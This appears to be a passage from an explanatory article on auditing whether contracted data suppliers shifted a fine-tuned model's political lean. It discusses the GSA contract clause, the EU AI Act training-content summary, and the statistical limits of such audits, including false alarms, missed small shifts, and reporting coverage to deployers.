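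The clause probably doesn't cover the data suppliers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause now defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. A supplier that only sold training answers would not normally do so. According to the alert, the clause also defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose weights, code and training data are public. That is nearly full access, although the definition doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints. GSA doesn't require contractors to offer such models.

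### What the EU summary contains

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. If the company's fine-tuning makes it the provider of a new general-purpose model under the Act, the company has to publish a summary of the data it added.

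That summary would contain very little information about politics. For 50,000 short answers, the company would tick the box for less than a billion tokens and describe the type of content in general terms. It would have to name private datasets from third parties only if they were publicly known. The Commission states that the template doesn't require details of specific data or the exact mix of sources. The company could therefore write identical summaries for Graham and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning economics answers.

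The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office doesn't check whether a model trained on any particular content.

So neither set of rules requires evidence about individual examples. That is probably for the best, because the methods often disagree, and a rule that required such evidence would mostly produce lists of political-looking text. Buyers would learn more from an audit like the one above, which measures the shift compared with a control and the effect of removing each supplier's data. US agencies can already ask vendors for bias tests and their methods, so they could request the comparison with a control now.

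### When the audit is wrong

If the company wrongly blames B, B loses a customer and perhaps its reputation, and the company pays for new data that may leave the model leaning just as far right. Even if none of the three suppliers had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm up to 14% of the time. B would also struggle to defend itself because it can't see the other suppliers' data. The company could let an independent auditor repeat the decisive runs with new seeds.

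How much evidence the company needs depends on what it plans to do. One clear result is enough to leave B out of the next order while the company checks further. To demand its money back, the company should have a repeated result and evidence that B's answers departed from B's instructions.

An audit that reports no shift can also be wrong. With 36 runs per version, the audit detects a shift of 0.02 about 80% of the time, but a shift of 0.01 only about 29%. If each of the three suppliers' data moved the model by 0.01, all three could easily pass when tested separately, even though together they moved it by 0.03. A report based only on reading the data is riskier still, because a reviewer could easily miss something like the country-music answers.

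The report should therefore state the smallest shift that the audit could reliably have detected, and the questions, languages and model version it covered. These details can easily be lost before they reach the deployer. A bank might read that the company found no political effect, without learning that the company tested only questions about taxes and policing, in English, on a version it has since replaced. The bank can't repeat the retraining, but it can test the model it received with its own survey questions, and test each new version before customers use it.
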